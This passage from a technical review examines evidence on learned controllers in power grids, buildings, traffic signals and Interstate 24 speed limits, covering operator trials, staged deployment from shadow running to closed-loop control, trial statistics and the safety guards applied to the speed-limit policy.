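| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The winning program used a neural network to predict the effects of actions and searched up to four steps ahead. It sent an alarm only when it found no sequence of actions that would remove an overload. It therefore sent fewer alarms than the runner-up, which reacted to most overloads as they appeared.

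The alarms were still not very useful. Of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, six had an alarm that came only ten minutes ahead, often just after the opponent had cut a major line. Judging by the published scores, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region, no better than guessing. At 0.63 alarms a day, the winner would have sent about 80 over the roughly 130 days it kept the grid running, yet it gave valid warning of only five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable warnings of dangers the program then survived, but an operator would have had to drop other work for each one.

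The organisers also gave two programs a simple alarm rule, which sent an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for a program that took no action, but only 10 for an expert program that simulated its options and acted. When they improved the rule by simulating the loss of further lines in advance, the figures rose to 21 and 13. A better program survives the simple cases in which a passive one fails, so its remaining failures are harder for a rule to predict.

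Marot and colleagues concluded that the best programs were not yet trustworthy enough, and that operators would keep making the decisions for the foreseeable future. That seems right for programs that blacked out the grid in a third of the weeks. But no operators took part in the contest, so the attention budget is based on assumptions about people rather than measurements.

### Tests with operators

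*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ACAT, a neural-network tool that recommends remedies when the loss of a component would push the grid beyond its limits. The test took place in a realistic control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The only participant, a research engineer with experience of real-time control-room operation, solved problems of about ten minutes each, with and without ACAT.

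The operator was slightly faster without ACAT's advice, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. His heart rate suggested a slightly higher mental load early in the task when he had the advice. He often disregarded it, partly because ACAT identified equipment by bus number rather than by the substation names operators know, and because its recommendations departed from normal operating practice. After about five minutes, when he had to communicate the plan to others, his mental load stayed high with or without ACAT. Faster advice can't shorten that part of the job.

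A single participant can't show how operators in general would react, and ACAT was an early prototype. Still, the problem with names would have been easy to find and fix before anyone measured trust.

TenneT got a much warmer response to GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI-based decision aid in a transmission company's control room. GridOptions is an optimiser rather than a trained policy. It offers several different plans for avoiding overloads up to 24 hours ahead, with evidence for and against each. The operator compares the plans instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer.

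In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, two needed help more often, and nobody failed. Their questionnaire answers gave a trust score of 69 out of 100. Three operators, two of them chosen because they had done so well on the tasks, then used the tool more freely and rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and the workload at zero.

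Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test never included poor advice. Operators could have earned the same scores by accepting all of the advice. In the freer session, they sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the drawing that shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew those actions. Skipping it saves time when the plan is familiar, but an unusual action would be easiest to notice in the drawing.

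The two studies had nine participants in total. More results should come from AI4REALNET, a project covering power, rail and air traffic that runs until March 2027 (AI4REALNET, 2026). CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's progress report to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but does not yet include results from operators.

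Other European assistants are at a similar stage. The German project ODAL works with the grid companies 50Hertz, TenneT and TransnetBW, and tests its assistant in real-time simulation, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *ODAL*. LF Energy's *AINETUS* presents an open-source assistant that grew out of AI4REALNET and is still at the "sandbox" stage. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports a plan to move this assistant from simulation to real operation and have it alert the operator when poor data rule out full autonomy.

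### Swissgrid's autopilot

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid, has gone furthest towards closed-loop operation. Its Optimizer decides when to activate balancing energy, an increase or cut in generation that corrects a mismatch between supply and demand. A model trained on two years of data forecasts the mismatch, and a conventional optimisation then picks the cheapest mix of three balancing products. The two cheaper products are slower, so they help only if the mismatch is forecast. The most expensive one responds automatically and covers whatever is left.

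The Optimizer went live as an advisory tool in May 2024. Dispatchers were sceptical, according to Swissgrid (2026), and asked "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" They hardly used it, partly because it took too much of their time. The company brought in interns to help increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an autopilot that activates balancing energy by itself, while dispatchers regularly check the results.

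At Swissgrid, advisory mode was part of the problem, because reading and carrying out the advice was extra work for operators who were already busy. The autopilot removed that work. This went against the usual expectation that people come to trust a tool by using its advice and only then let it act alone.

Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a presentation to market participants, gives these results:

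- The autopilot performs 96% of activations.
- The average forecast error is 51 megawatts, against 81 for the dispatchers.
- Projected annual costs are €198 million, against €256 million for the dispatchers, a cut of 23%.

The company's 2025 annual report puts the savings so far at tens of millions of francs. The 23% is a projection, however, and the presentation doesn't specify the periods compared. Extreme imbalances were rarer in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, so a before-and-after comparison could overstate the autopilot's benefit.

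Swissgrid could take this step partly because mistakes are easy to correct. If the forecast is wrong, the automatic reserve makes up the difference, or the autopilot buys energy in the opposite direction. Such reversals rose by about 10% under the autopilot, but the savings from using 28% less of the expensive reserve more than covered their cost. A bad substation change on an overloaded grid, however, may leave no time for a correction.

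A new pricing system then threatened the forecasts. Since January 2026, it has encouraged electricity traders and suppliers to help correct the national imbalance. If the autopilot and the traders both respond to the same shortage, they can overcorrect. Swissgrid warned beforehand that its model could not predict this behaviour, because the training data contained nothing like it. It proposed combining the old model with one trained on recent data. For its specialists, it planned joint training and a weekly newsletter.

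### Voltage control in Jiangsu

Unlike Swissgrid's autopilot, a prototype in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China, uses reinforcement learning. It controls voltage, which grid companies keep within a narrow band by adjusting generators, switching capacitors and changing transformer settings. Solar power makes this harder. *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control* (2026) describes a grid around Nagano, Japan, where the conventional method sets generator voltages for the most severe conditions and so makes little use of generators the rest of the time.

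*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports that the prototype ran in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company and exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. The policy took less than 20 milliseconds to compute new settings. Its goals were to keep voltages in range and reduce transmission losses without overloading any line.

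The reported evidence is from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. State Grid doesn't seem to have published how many of the policy's settings reached the equipment without a dispatcher's approval, or whether the prototype still runs. A program "deployed in the control centre" could be in shadow running, advisory mode or closed-loop operation, so the Jiangsu prototype is weak evidence that a grid company has let a learned policy act alone.

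*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) gives more detail about a very similar system in East China, without naming the province. The researchers had about 9,000 snapshots taken five minutes apart, trained the policy on 6,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The policy corrected every voltage violation in at most two rounds of adjustments. A version that also aimed to reduce losses cut them by about 1%.

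The control centre's automatic voltage control was already running around the clock, so these gains are relative to a serious baseline. But the researchers calculated them with grid software rather than measuring them on the lines. If the 9,000 snapshots were consecutive, they cover only a month, and the test covers about ten days. The researchers also recommend retraining the policy every day, which would be impossible under a review process like NERC's if each retraining counted as new logic.

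### From shadow running to closed-loop operation

These cases suggest what to test before giving a controller more freedom. The thresholds below are examples, and each grid company would have to set its own.

In shadow running, engineers can simulate each of the controller's proposals on the grid as it was at that moment, including the loss of any single component. A full year would cover every season. Engineers should count the harmful proposals, how many of those the controller flagged as uncertain, and how many alarms a dispatcher would have received. A company might move on if the controller flagged nine out of ten harmful proposals and sent no more than one alarm per shift. The 2021 winner would have stayed within the alarm limit but flagged too few of its harmful proposals.

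In advisory mode, the first problem to appear is that nobody uses the tool, as happened at Swissgrid. But measuring success by how often dispatchers accept the advice rewards automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. Suppose 95 of 100 proposals are good. A dispatcher who accepts everything is right 95 times, while a careful one who rejects three of the five bad proposals, but also five good ones, is right 93 times. The careful dispatcher scores slightly lower, even though the other accepted all five bad proposals.

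A fairer test would mix bad proposals with good ones in a training simulator and score operators' responses to each kind separately. It should include dispatchers at the end of a night shift, since people check less when they are tired. Neither the TenneT study nor the ACAT study planted bad proposals, so they don't measure how strong automation bias is among grid operators.

Closed-loop operation can start with a few small, reversible actions. For the first few months, the controller could announce each action two minutes ahead and carry it out unless the dispatcher objects. The test for allowing more actions is a surprise handover in the simulator. An instructor switches the controller off during a busy hour and measures how long the dispatcher takes to understand the situation and act. If the dispatcher needs eight minutes and a typical overload must be corrected within five, the dispatcher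 can't serve as a fallback.

Dispatchers also lose practice as the controller takes over. With 96% of activations automated, someone who used to make 50 a week would make two. Manual shifts would maintain their skill, but if Swissgrid ran one shift in ten by hand, it would give up roughly a tenth of its projected €58 million in annual savings. Practice in a simulator is probably cheaper, though less realistic.

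Alarms are hardest to get right, because a controller is most likely to be uncertain just after a line has failed, when the dispatcher is already busiest. One remedy is an earlier, conditional warning, for example that the controller has no workable response if a particular line fails in the next hour. The improved alarm rule in the contest worked roughly this way. When there is no time for a warning, the controller should hand over to a conventional automatic scheme rather than to a person.

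A company should also go back a stage when conditions change, because a major retraining, a new line or a new pricing system can make earlier test results irrelevant.

### Whether a person should approve each action

Those who want people to keep making the final decision can cite the contest, where even the best programs blacked out the grid in a third of the weeks and often gave no usable warning. Dispatchers also know things that are missing from the data, such as a repair crew at a substation or a breaker that sticks, and someone has to be able to explain the decision afterwards. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis at TenneT, argues that dispatchers should do more than approve an AI's proposals. It criticises current tools for working in one direction only and calls for dispatchers and AI to work out remedies together.

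The opposing argument is that operators may not have time to check a recommendation. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant that recommends switching actions in under a second and leaves the choice to the operator. That works well if the operator has ten minutes. With 30 seconds left, the operator can only accept the recommendation or do nothing, so approval becomes a formality. Grid companies already let protection relays and frequency control act without human approval.

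Having a dispatcher approve a controller's proposals is useful when the dispatcher has time to check them, information the controller lacks, and another option to choose. Planning for the next day, the kind of work GridOptions was built for, usually meets all three conditions, but correcting voltage every few seconds meets none.

Dispatchers could approve limits on the controller's actions instead of approving each action. At the start of each hour, for example, a dispatcher might allow the controller to change the output of ten named power stations by up to 5%, and withdraw that permission when a storm is coming. Dispatchers would then have time to make each decision, and a fixed safety layer could enforce the limits between decisions.

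## Running a field trial that measures the benefit

Once a controller is in closed-loop operation, its owner can measure what it saves. But a junction or building can have only one controller at a time, so the owner has to estimate how the same period would have gone under the other one. Many published savings depend on a poor estimate.

### Trial designs

A before-and-after trial compares a period under the old controller with a later period under the new one. It is cheap, but anything else that changed in between gets mixed up with the controller's effect. A mild winter, for example, lowers a heating bill whatever the controller does. Engineers can correct for this with degree-days, which add up how far each day's outdoor temperature fell below a chosen base. A new supermarket or a change in working habits is much harder to correct for. Trials at road junctions are especially sensitive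 to such changes because delay rises much faster than traffic near capacity. If traffic grows by 5% between the two periods, a good controller can appear to have increased delay.

A matched-site trial adds a similar site that keeps its old controller. Suppose the average journey through the test junction falls from 60 seconds to 54, while at the comparison junction it falls from 60 to 57 over the same months. About half of the improvement at the test junction would probably have happened anyway. The comparison accounts for weather and general growth in demand, but not for roadworks at only one of the sites. The two junctions shouldn't be neighbours, because a new controller at one changes when cars arrive at the other.

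In an alternating trial, two controllers take turns at the same site, so both run in the same season and with mostly the same drivers. Each controller starts with the conditions the other left, so the right interval depends on how long those conditions last. A queue usually clears within minutes, so a junction can alternate by day, or by hour if the analysts drop the first part of each hour. The DeepMind and Trane chiller experiments alternated by day and excluded the first two hours after each handover. A heavy concrete building may take days to warm up or cool down, so alternating by week or longer is safer. Tossing a coin for the order within each pair of days also prevents one controller from running every Friday.

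Alternating the controllers by day can't reveal slow effects. If quicker journeys attract more drivers over a year, part of the gain disappears, but the extra traffic appears on both controllers' days. A long comparison with matched sites is better for measuring such effects.

All three designs leave two problems. First, a learned controller often arrives with new cameras, and some of the gain may come from detecting traffic better. The owner could find out how much by also running the old controller with the new cameras. Second, the old controller may be badly tuned. An alternating trial can measure the difference between the two controllers very precisely, but it can't show how much of that difference retuning the old one would have achieved, so it makes sense to retune it before the trial starts.

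### How many days an alternating trial needs

Suppose a learned controller really does cut the average journey time by 5%, and a city wants to detect this by alternating days. The daily average varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 15%, because of weather, events and breakdowns. The calculation assumes that:

- each day counts as one measurement, and days are independent of one another;
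- both controllers have the same spread and run for the same number of days, *n*;
- neither controller affects the next day's traffic;
- the city accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real gain.

The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 15 × √(2/*n*) percentage points. To count as a finding, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. It will vary around the true gain, so to clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in all:

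5 = 2.80 × 15 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × (2.80 × 15/5)² ≈ 142

The city needs 142 days under each controller, 284 in total. If it uses only weekdays, the trial lasts about 57 weeks.

| True gain | Days per controller, 15% spread | Days per controller, 8% spread |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16 | 5 |
| 10% | 36 | 11 |
| 5% | 142 | 41 |
| 1% | 3,532 | 1,005 |

Reducing the spread is usually easier than running a longer trial. Analysts can adjust for each day's traffic count, or exclude days with a major crash under a rule written beforehand. They can also compare the controllers on neighbouring days, which tend to be alike. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5, comparing the two days within each pair halves the requirement to 71 days per controller. In a before-and-after trial, the similarity between neighbouring days makes the comparison less reliable, because a wet fortnight falls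 entirely in one period.

Counting more cars hardly helps. The same rain affects all ten thousand journeys on a rainy day, so they are much closer to one independent measurement than to ten thousand.

### Three faults in building trials

Buildings have the largest collection of field results. The Purdue-led review *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) aimed to cover every peer-reviewed test of these two methods in real heating and cooling systems. Only 4% of the 2,892 relevant papers were field studies. The 104 papers reviewed cover 52 tests in homes and 154 in commercial buildings. Many left out basic facts, and the reviewers had to contact authors about 45 of them.

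Khabbazi and colleagues identified three choices that tend to inflate savings. The first was to measure the new controller in the real building but simulate the old one. For example, if a hypothetical building uses 88 units of energy under the new controller and a model estimates 100 under the old one, the calculated saving is 12%. But if the old controller's true figure could be anywhere from 90 to 110, the saving could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. They point out that model errors are often as large as the savings themselves. Researchers also tune these models by hand, and may unconsciously settle on a version that makes the old controller look wasteful. Tests with simulated baselines reported higher savings in both homes and commercial buildings, but there were too few of these tests to rule out chance.

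Researchers also controlled only part of the building in 110 of the 154 commercial tests. If the new controller lets one office cool down at night, heat flows in through the wall from the office next door. Suppose heating in the first office falls from 100 units to 75 while heating in the second rises from 100 to 110. Measuring only the first office gives a saving of 25%, but the saving across both is 7.5%. Commercial tests on part of a building had average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for whole buildings, a statistically significant difference.

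The third fault was that many tests were too short. Nearly half of the commercial tests with a known length, and 29% of those in homes, lasted less than a week. Walls and floors store heat, so a new controller that lowers the temperature can draw on heat left by the old one. Suppose a building uses 1,000 units a day under the old controller, the new one truly saves 10%, and the concrete releases 400 units as it cools. A two-day test would then measure 1,400 units instead of 2,000, a saving of 30%. Over 30 days, the same 400 units would raise the measured saving only from 10% to 11%. Alternating the controllers daily in such a building would add to the error, because the old controller would use extra energy to reheat the building on its days.

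The average cost saving in homes was 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones. Some of that gap may have causes other than test length, since the short and long tests were in different buildings.

### The savings that remain

Khabbazi and colleagues then kept only the tests they considered reliable. These compared the new controller with measurements of the old one, covered a whole building or a large part of one, and lasted at least seven days.

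| Step | Tests removed | Tests left |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | | 206 |
| Simulated baseline | 54 | 152 |
| Small part of a building, or a small test chamber | 70 | 82 |
| Shorter than seven days | 13 | 69 |
| Incomplete reporting | 16 | 53 |

The 53 remaining tests come from 30 papers, so 71% of the papers dropped out. Not all of those made unreliable claims about savings, because some had other aims. One tested for a day whether a building's heaters could help steady the grid's frequency, and a day may be enough for that.

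In the reliable tests, energy bills fell by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, and energy use fell by 22% and 15%, respectively. These averages weight each test by its length, so a year-long test counts about 52 times as much as a one-week test. In individual tests, the change in energy use ranged from a 0.4% increase to a 60% decrease.

The averages are probably still somewhat high, partly because researchers are less likely to write up a trial that failed. The filters also cover how researchers measured the old controller but not whether anyone had tuned it, so a trial that replaced a badly neglected schedule can pass all of them. Only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals for their savings.

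### Reinforcement learning and model predictive control in the same data

Model predictive control accounts for 183 of the 206 field tests and reinforcement learning for only 23. The 16% and 13% that people sometimes cite as evidence for learned control are therefore mainly evidence for model predictive control.

Only three of the reinforcement-learning tests took place in homes. They lasted three, five and five days, short of the seven-day minimum, so the 16% comes entirely from model predictive control. The 13% seems to as well, because no commercial reinforcement-learning test that reported a cost saving met all three conditions, judging by the review's summary of each paper.

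For energy use there is more to go on. Four papers with reinforcement learning appear to meet the conditions:

| Site | Days | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use building, Nashville | 365 | 13.1–14.3% |
| Chiller plants in the DeepMind and Trane experiments | 90 | 9–13% |
| Single-storey office building, Pittsburgh | 78 | 16.7% |
| School in Granada, which also used model predictive control | 43 | 33% |

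Without the school, where the summary doesn't separate the two methods, the average saving weighted by duration is between 13% and 14%. This is close to the 15% for all reliable commercial tests, but the Nashville building accounts for more than half of the weight. The data show no sign that reinforcement learning saves more than model predictive control, and are too limited to conclude that it saves less.

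Only one other paper tried both methods, and it reported savings of 18% to 39% over 25 to 27 days in an office at a university in Syracuse, New York. Savings measured in a small part of a building tend to be too high. Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings*, also found a lack of long-term studies.

### The 23% cut in Salford

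Traffic signals have far fewer field results, and the best documented come from VivaCity (formerly Vivacity Labs). Its reinforcement-learning controller went live in Greater Manchester in 2020. According to the firm's account in Highways News, by 2021 a single policy was running five junctions on a main road along the border between Manchester and Salford. At one junction, the firm was comparing its controller with the old one from 7am to 7pm without constant human monitoring.

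The reported gains shrank as the evidence improved. In simulation, the controller cut average waiting time by 45% compared with vehicle-actuated control. Early street results showed journey times 30% shorter on key routes, and the firm later settled on 23%. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, because waiting is only part of a journey and a given percentage cut in waiting shortens the whole trip by a smaller percentage.

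The 23% comes from one junction. VivaCity (2022) reports an average of 55 seconds for 103,525 journeys under the old system and 43 seconds for 57,660 journeys under its own. The firm's summary doesn't include the number of days. If we assume the cameras recorded 4,000 journeys a day, the learned controller would have run for about 14 days. With a day-to-day spread of 15%, that would be enough to detect a gain of 23%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

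Selection is a bigger worry. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire, the digital programme for a county where VivaCity also ran trials, the 23% came from a junction in Salford in 2021, after trials at 15 junctions over four years. VivaCity doesn't seem to have published comparable figures for most of the others. If the true gain were 5% at each of 15 junctions, and each measurement had a standard error of 5 percentage points, the highest measured gain would average about 14%.

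David Watts of Transport for Greater Manchester told the journalist Katie Searles that the pandemic had perhaps limited opportunities to compare the systems. He said it did show how the controller responded to huge changes in traffic.

### The 2022 tests in Salford

Later tests gave smaller gains. UKTIN's *Smart Junctions 5G* (2023) describes a project that VivaCity led with Transport for Greater Manchester and the start-up Weaver Labs, mainly to try out a private 5G network for the sensors. In June and July 2022, VivaCity compared its controller with SCOOT, the adaptive system already in use there.

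| Site | Days compared | Change in journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring four-arm junctions, 4G | Wednesday to Friday | −13% |
| Pair of pedestrian crossings, 4G | Fridays | −5% |
| The same crossings, 5G | Wednesdays | −6% |

The measurement was careful. Cameras recorded scrambled number plates at 14 points before and after the junctions, and software matched them to calculate journey times for most vehicles. The same program removed vehicles that had stopped on the way, whichever controller was running. Comparing only the same days of the week removed error from day-of-week differences in traffic.

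The learned controller ran the crossings for very few days, though, apparently a single Friday on 4G and a single Wednesday on 5G out of six weeks of data. Comparing one day with five others gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points if the day-to-day spread is 15%, and 5.5 points if it is 5%. In either case, neither the 5% nor the 6% is distinguishable from no change. The 13% is more reliable if it came from three days under the learned controller and about 23 under SCOOT, which would give a standard error of 9 points with the larger spread and 3 with the smaller. VivaCity didn't publish the spread, so a reader can't tell which applies.

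The 5G result also looks odd because it was the better of the two at the crossings, even though the sensors there had an acceptable connection only 61% of the time that week, compared with 95% and 97% at the two junctions on 4G. When a sensor drops out, the controller substitutes a safe default value and, as UKTIN explains, effectively can't detect any vehicles or pedestrians. The connection may have been working well on the day of the test, which came after several fixes. It is at least as likely that the difference between a Wednesday and a Friday had nothing to do with the controller.

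### Cambridge and a recalibrated baseline

Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Signals Pilot* describes a harder test for the learned controller. The plan included a junction run by MOVA, the British system for isolated junctions, and a busier area run by SCOOT. The partnership wanted to measure waiting times for pedestrians and cyclists, and journey times for buses and cars.

Connecting Cambridgeshire quotes VivaCity's chief executive, Mark Nicholson, as reporting "similar journey times for motor traffic to a top-performing recalibrated MOVA8 system". VivaCity puts the improvement in local journey times at 1%. With an 8% spread, detecting a gain that small would take about 2,000 days in total, or five and a half years, so it is sensible to treat the two systems as equal.

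Pedestrians waited 30% less when the controller gave them priority. That may be valuable to a city that wants more people to walk, but it is weak evidence that learning helped. Almost any controller can cut pedestrians' waiting time if engineers set it to favour them, and some of the gain may have come from the cameras, which could detect crowds that the old equipment couldn't.

The gain was 23% in Salford but roughly zero in Cambridge. The junctions and conventional systems were different, but I expect the state of the baseline explains much of the gap.

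VivaCity itself says in Highways News that SCOOT's performance can fall by up to 30% over time, because recalibration is manual and too expensive for many authorities. If the Salford junction had deteriorated that far, so that journeys took 30% longer than with fresh settings, a recalibrated SCOOT would have averaged about 42 seconds, compared with 43 for the learned controller.

That is the extreme case, and the 30% figure comes from a competitor of SCOOT. VivaCity doesn't say in its published accounts whether anyone recalibrated SCOOT before the Salford trials. Still, a city that can't tell how old its settings are should be wary of any gain smaller than retuning might bring.

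VivaCity could fairly reply that real cities do neglect their signals, so a controller that keeps itself tuned is worth having even if it only matches a freshly tuned MOVA. Watts expressed a similar hope when he told Searles that the AI might not need the long-term checking that existing systems often require. Testing this claim would mean leaving both controllers alone for two or three years and then comparing them again. Nobody seems to have done that, and a frozen policy may also drift out of tune.

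The Cambridge pilot could also have shown what the training added beyond the cameras, by comparing the learned policy with a non-AI algorithm that used the same cameras. According to the Greater Cambridge Partnership, one of the pilot's junctions ran on such an algorithm, VivaCity's "Max Occupancy", from 7 July 2021. The partners don't appear to have published that comparison.

### The missing evaluation and what followed the trials

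VivaCity says the Cambridgeshire trial was independently evaluated, and it presented some of the findings at a conference on traffic signals. Its summary doesn't name the evaluator, and the findings listed are about the sensors (for example, that they were as accurate as wire loops by day and night), not journey times. The evaluation itself doesn't seem to be public. For Manchester, VivaCity wrote in Future Transport News' *Vivacity’s Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals* that it would try to get an independent party to assess performance, but no such assessment seems to have appeared. All the published journey times therefore come from VivaCity or its partners.

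VivaCity's later *Smart Junctions Early Adopter Programme* offered councils a better arrangement, with validation by an outside consultant and monthly reports comparing the firm's controller with the existing one. A council that joins a programme like this should ask for the right to publish the results, including the number of days measured and how much the results varied from day to day.

VivaCity's next big launch, in March 2023, left the choice of green times to conventional controllers. ITS UK's *VivaCity launches new AI signal control technology to optimise travel network performance* describes "AI for Detection", which sends data from the firm's cameras to a city's existing signal system. Leeds had over 180 of these sensors at 25 sites. The learned part recognises buses, cyclists and pedestrians. This product is much easier to sell to a city than a learned controller, because it replaces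 wire loops that wear out and leaves the control logic alone.

UKTIN lists further street tests of the reinforcement-learning controller in Manchester among the project's next steps. VivaCity doesn't seem to have announced since then that the controller entered permanent service there or in Cambridge. The deployments that Chen and colleagues overlooked in their 2022 review were therefore trials.

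## Variable speed limits on Interstate 24 as a worked example

A learned controller in Tennessee has gone beyond trials like VivaCity's and entered permanent service. Since 8 March 2024 it has set the speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. The limits appear on 67 overhead sign gantries, spaced about half a mile apart in each direction.

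Variable speed limits mainly warn drivers of slow traffic ahead. Successive gantries before a queue show 60, 50, 40 and then 30 mph, so that drivers slow down gradually instead of braking hard when they see it.

The system arrived in three stages, and many of the published results mix them up:

- On 20 June 2023 the signs went live, with hand-written rules that kept the limit close to the speed of the traffic.
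- On 17 September 2023 the state added new decision-support software, which still used hand-written rules.
- On 8 March 2024 the learned policy took over.

### What the policy measures, chooses and earns

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, describe the controller, which a team at Vanderbilt University developed with the state. Every 30 seconds, each gantry's controller takes in five numbers:

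- the speed of the traffic at its own radar sensor;
- the occupancy there, which is the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor's detection zone;
- the speed and the occupancy at the next gantry upstream, where the traffic is coming from;
- the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream, which drivers will reach next.

Every gantry uses a copy of the same policy, which picks a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The program starts at the downstream end of the road and works upstream, so each choice can take account of the limit drivers will see next.

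The reward in training was a weighted sum of three terms. The first penalised high limits in congested traffic, the second encouraged limits to fall smoothly on the approach to a queue, and the third encouraged high limits whenever traffic allowed. Without the third term, a policy could probably have scored well by showing 30 mph all day. None of the terms measured crashes, so the policy learned to produce a pattern of limits that engineers expect to prevent crashes.

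### From seven simulated miles to the road

The engineers trained the policy on seven simulated miles of the westbound road, with eight gantries and one busy ramp. For the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the main road, enough to create a queue. They halved the flow in the second hour so the queue could clear. They assumed only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although each of those drivers also slows the cars behind.

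The same policy then ran, without retraining, in a simulation of the full 17 miles with 34 gantries, several bottlenecks and different levels of driver compliance. This was possible because each controller needs only local measurements. Traffic moved better and speeds varied less than under the rule-based algorithm first used on the road.

The state had planned to develop the system on real data. Castro and Barbour (2025), in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, explain that supply problems delayed the gantries and sensors until June 2023, so the team used simulation instead. The US Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) concludes from this experience that developers should ideally wait until the sensors work reliably. But the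 team developed this policy without waiting, and it was still deployed on the road, so the advice may be too strict for a controller with so few inputs.

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulated sensor readings differed more from real ones than real readings differed from one day to another. The simulated sensors also reported once a minute, while the real ones report an average over the last 90 seconds every 30 seconds.

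From 1 January to 8 March 2024 the policy ran in shadow mode on live data, and the engineers adjusted the guards around it until they were satisfied with its behaviour. Each later version spends about a month on live data at Vanderbilt, then has to pass a checklist when connected to the state's traffic software before it goes onto the road. The team had made 16 releases by December 2024. No outside safety authority appears in the published accounts, which is consistent with the usual practice of road authorities approving their own traffic control.

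A diagram in the 2024 paper shows a traffic-centre operator accepting each plan before it reaches the gantries. An operator could hardly approve every speed limit, because 67 gantries updating twice a minute would need 134 approvals a minute. The system almost certainly sets the limits automatically, with the operator approving only slower decisions such as closing a lane. The state's software does check the limits before posting them.

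### The four guards

Four guards limit what the policy can show. They act in this order:

1. *Step-down mask.* The federal manual on traffic signs lets the limit fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. Before the policy chooses, the program removes any limit more than 10 mph above the one at the next gantry downstream. Limits can rise by any amount once drivers leave the queue.
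2. *Speed matching.* The traffic centre wants limits close to the real speed of the traffic, so that it can explain them to drivers. If the policy picks 30, or picks 70 when traffic is dense, the program replaces the choice with the traffic speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10. A replacement for 30 must also respect the 10 mph rule. Choices of 40, 50 and 60 go through unchanged.
3. *Local maximum.* Some stretches have a permanent maximum of 65 or 55 mph, and operators can set a temporary one for roadworks. The program lowers any limit above it.
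4. *Bounce removal.* A single gantry may not show a higher limit than both its neighbours, as in 30, 60, 50. The program lowers it to the higher of the two neighbouring limits.

Some researchers think that unusual speed limits could break up waves of stop-and-go traffic. Zhang and colleagues accept that the second guard, speed matching, rules out such limits.

### Four gantries by hand

In this invented example, drivers pass gantry A first and gantry D last. There is one queue after A and another after D. Because of roadworks, the limit at B can be at most 55 mph. D is the last gantry on the system, so the program assumes a limit of 70 mph beyond it.

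| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic speed, mph | 27 | 57 | 58 | 34 |
| Highest limit the mask allows | 70 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Policy's choice | 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| After speed matching | 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| After the local maximum | 30 | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| After bounce removal | 30 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

The program begins at D. The policy picks 30, but traffic is moving at 34, so speed matching raises the limit to 40. C may then show at most 50, although its traffic is moving at 58, and B may show at most 60. At A the policy picks 30, which already matches the traffic. The roadworks maximum then lowers B to 55. B is still higher than both A and C, so the last guard lowers it to 50.

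The final limits satisfy all the rules on steps and bounces. However, drivers at B are going 57 mph where the limit is 50, so removing the bounce worked against the aim of keeping limits close to the traffic speed.

A later guard can also break the 10 mph rule. Say the policy chooses 70, 70, 60 and 50 for the four gantries, and this time the roadworks maximum of 55 is at C. Drivers then see 70, 70, 55 and 50, a drop of 15 mph between B and C. The mask compared B with C's original 60, and the program doesn't pass the lowered limit back upstream. Bounce removal doesn't help, because B is no higher than A. The state's software may catch this in its final check, but it would be safer to apply the 10 mph rule again after all the other guards.

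The two papers give different formulas for the last guard. In the 2024 version, the program lowers a bounce to the *lower* of its neighbours. In the table, that would lower B to 30, giving 30, 30, 50, 40. C would then be a bounce, but the program has already passed it on its way back from D. The 2025 version can't create a new bounce like this, because it never lowers a gantry below either neighbour. The earlier formula may be a misprint, but anyone copying the design should use the later one.

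### What 98% without an override means

During the first six months, the system made 34 million decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's choices reached the signs unchanged up to 98% of the time. That figure covers the whole day and excludes gantries with a lower local maximum speed limit.

| Share of choices unchanged | All day | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|
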